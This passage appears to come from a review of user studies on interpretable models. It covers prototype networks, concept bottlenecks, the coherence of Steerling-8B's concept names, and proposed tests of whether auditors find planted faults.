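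*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores, although ProtoPNet bases its predictions on them. This is a good objection to the four-way task, because the scores would have helped people see which species the model predicted. But the scores would not have shown whether that prediction was right, so the objection explains less well why people believed wrong predictions.

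Newer prototype models may be easier to follow. *DisParQ* (2026) showed 120 people pictures of one prototype and asked which of four regions in a new picture the model would match with it. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with DisParQ as with PIP-Net, an earlier prototype network, and 2.1 times as high as with another method, CFM. For example, if people were right half the time with PIP-Net, they would be right 60% of the time with DisParQ. The task tests whether people recognise what a prototype stands for, which they need to do before they can judge a prediction.

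In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who saw prototypes were better at anticipating when a program would fail at a car-racing game than people who saw no explanation. Their overall confidence did not rise. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 25 people.

### Named concepts as advice

A concept bottleneck gives people names to check instead of pictures to compare. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues report two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly, and received one of four kinds of help:

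| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts were two to four percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They also did only slightly better than if they had copied the model, which was right 80% of the time. The clearest benefit was on emails that the model had misclassified, where people who saw fixed concepts judged 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction.

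About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did so. Without them, that group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, which is only just significantly better than the prediction alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help people who use them actively. But excluding inactive people from only one group makes the comparison less fair, because those who remain may have been more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since being careful may help more when the concepts are easy to check, as a striped chest is.

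People also missed most of the errors in the concepts. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts for sparrows and 22% for emails, and they rarely changed correct ones.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin lesions with a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Seven of the 12 changed concept scores, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Those seven were about as accurate (78.6%) as the other five (78.0%).

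Changing concepts may still have made the specialists trust the model less. They agreed with the model on 82% of the lesions where they changed nothing, but with its first answer on 66% of the lesions where they made changes. This difference may also have arisen because they chose to examine lesions on which the model already looked wrong. The study had no group without concepts, so it can't show whether concepts improved the specialists' diagnoses.

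Furby and colleagues did include such a group in a second study, in which 104 lay people played blackjack with a model's advice. Showing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly increase it further. Each group had 13 people, so these figures are rough. Neither this study nor the one by Bogani and colleagues compared concepts with a post-hoc explanation of a separate black box.

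### Whether people recognise Guide Labs' concepts

Bogani and colleagues used six concepts to avoid overloading people. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 named concepts, and another language model wrote the names. A concept can have a fluent name even when the texts grouped under it form no meaningful category, so in 2026 the company tested whether people could recognise the concepts.

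It sampled 100 concepts and listed the words most typical of each, using the formula

lift = share of the concept's passages with the word / share of all passages with the word

A word that appears in 2% of a concept's passages and 0.1% of all passages has a lift of 20. Nine annotators saw the word lists without the concepts' names. They named each list themselves and rated from 1 to 5 how well its words formed a recognisable concept.

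The 303 ratings averaged 3.52, with 55% at 4 or 5, 27% at 3, and 17% at 1 or 2. Agreement between annotators was moderate. The intraclass correlation was 0.43, so less than half of the variation in ratings came from differences between the concepts. All the annotators agreed about whether the list was coherent on 53% of the concepts.

In a second phase, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the word list for each of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written the names. Guide Labs' labels averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators. Names that belonged to similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the annotators were not approving every plausible phrase.

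*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that the study checks the company's method of naming concepts, not each concept. Some word lists were noisy, some concepts required expertise the annotators may have lacked, and the annotators judged names against words rather than the original passages. The study is good evidence that many of the names make sense, but it did not test whether people can use them to predict or correct what Steerling-8B writes.

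### Auditors and developers

Most participants in these experiments were lay people who spent a few minutes with a model. Auditors and developers have more time and training, and may benefit most from interpretable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, saw from the weights that their model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design the unusual apartments. They note that finding such a weakness in a black box would have been harder. The researchers in the pneumonia and manhole projects found faults in a similar way.

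*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) illustrates what an auditor can gain from a model that can be read directly. It applied LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around individual predictions, to an interpretable model whose most important features could be read off exactly. LIME's top ten features included about six of the true ten (a Jaccard index of 0.45, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists), and larger samples did not correct its ranking. No auditors took part, so the result shows how accurate their information would be but not how well they would use it.

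The argument from auditors is persuasive for faults that affect many cases, but not for unusual individual cases, because an auditor may never see a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Ordinary users do see such cases, and visible weights made them less likely to correct the model's price. An auditor could reduce this problem by adding warnings for unusual cases.

The argument also weakens part of the case for interpretable models. If only trained auditors can follow a risk score, publishing it does little to help a defendant dispute it. Subject expertise is not enough either, since the dermatology specialists gained no clear benefit from changing concepts.

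### A test for auditors

A good test for auditors would measure how many known faults they find. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) shows one way to set this up. It trained a ProtoPNet on bird photographs with misleading patches added, and identified 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes as clearly matching the patches. Users then had to find and remove these prototypes. For example, a user who removed 30 prototypes, including 18 of the 27, would have found two thirds of the faults and removed 12 prototypes not on the list. Time also matters, because looking at every prototype for ten seconds would take over four hours.

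The test also needs a comparison. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. For auditors, the measure could be the share of faults they find in an interpretable model minus the share they find in the same time in a black box with post-hoc tools. A third group should receive only the data and the model's predictions, because good auditors may find many faults without any explanation.

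*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a randomised design that measures professional analysts' accuracy, confidence and time against a control with no explanation. Confidence is worth measuring because an explanation does harm if it makes auditors more certain but no more accurate. Some of the models should contain no planted faults, so that auditors can't score well by flagging everything.

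Developers also read models to learn about the data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) had participants draw five managerial insights from an additive model for a fictional bicycle-hire company. That task is closer to this kind of work than guessing prices is. To check whether such insights are true, researchers would need data with known causes.

Planting faults would also let researchers test repairs, which they could not do for the asthma curve in the pneumonia model. They would still have the clean data, so they could measure whether an auditor's repair makes the model more accurate or only makes it look more sensible.
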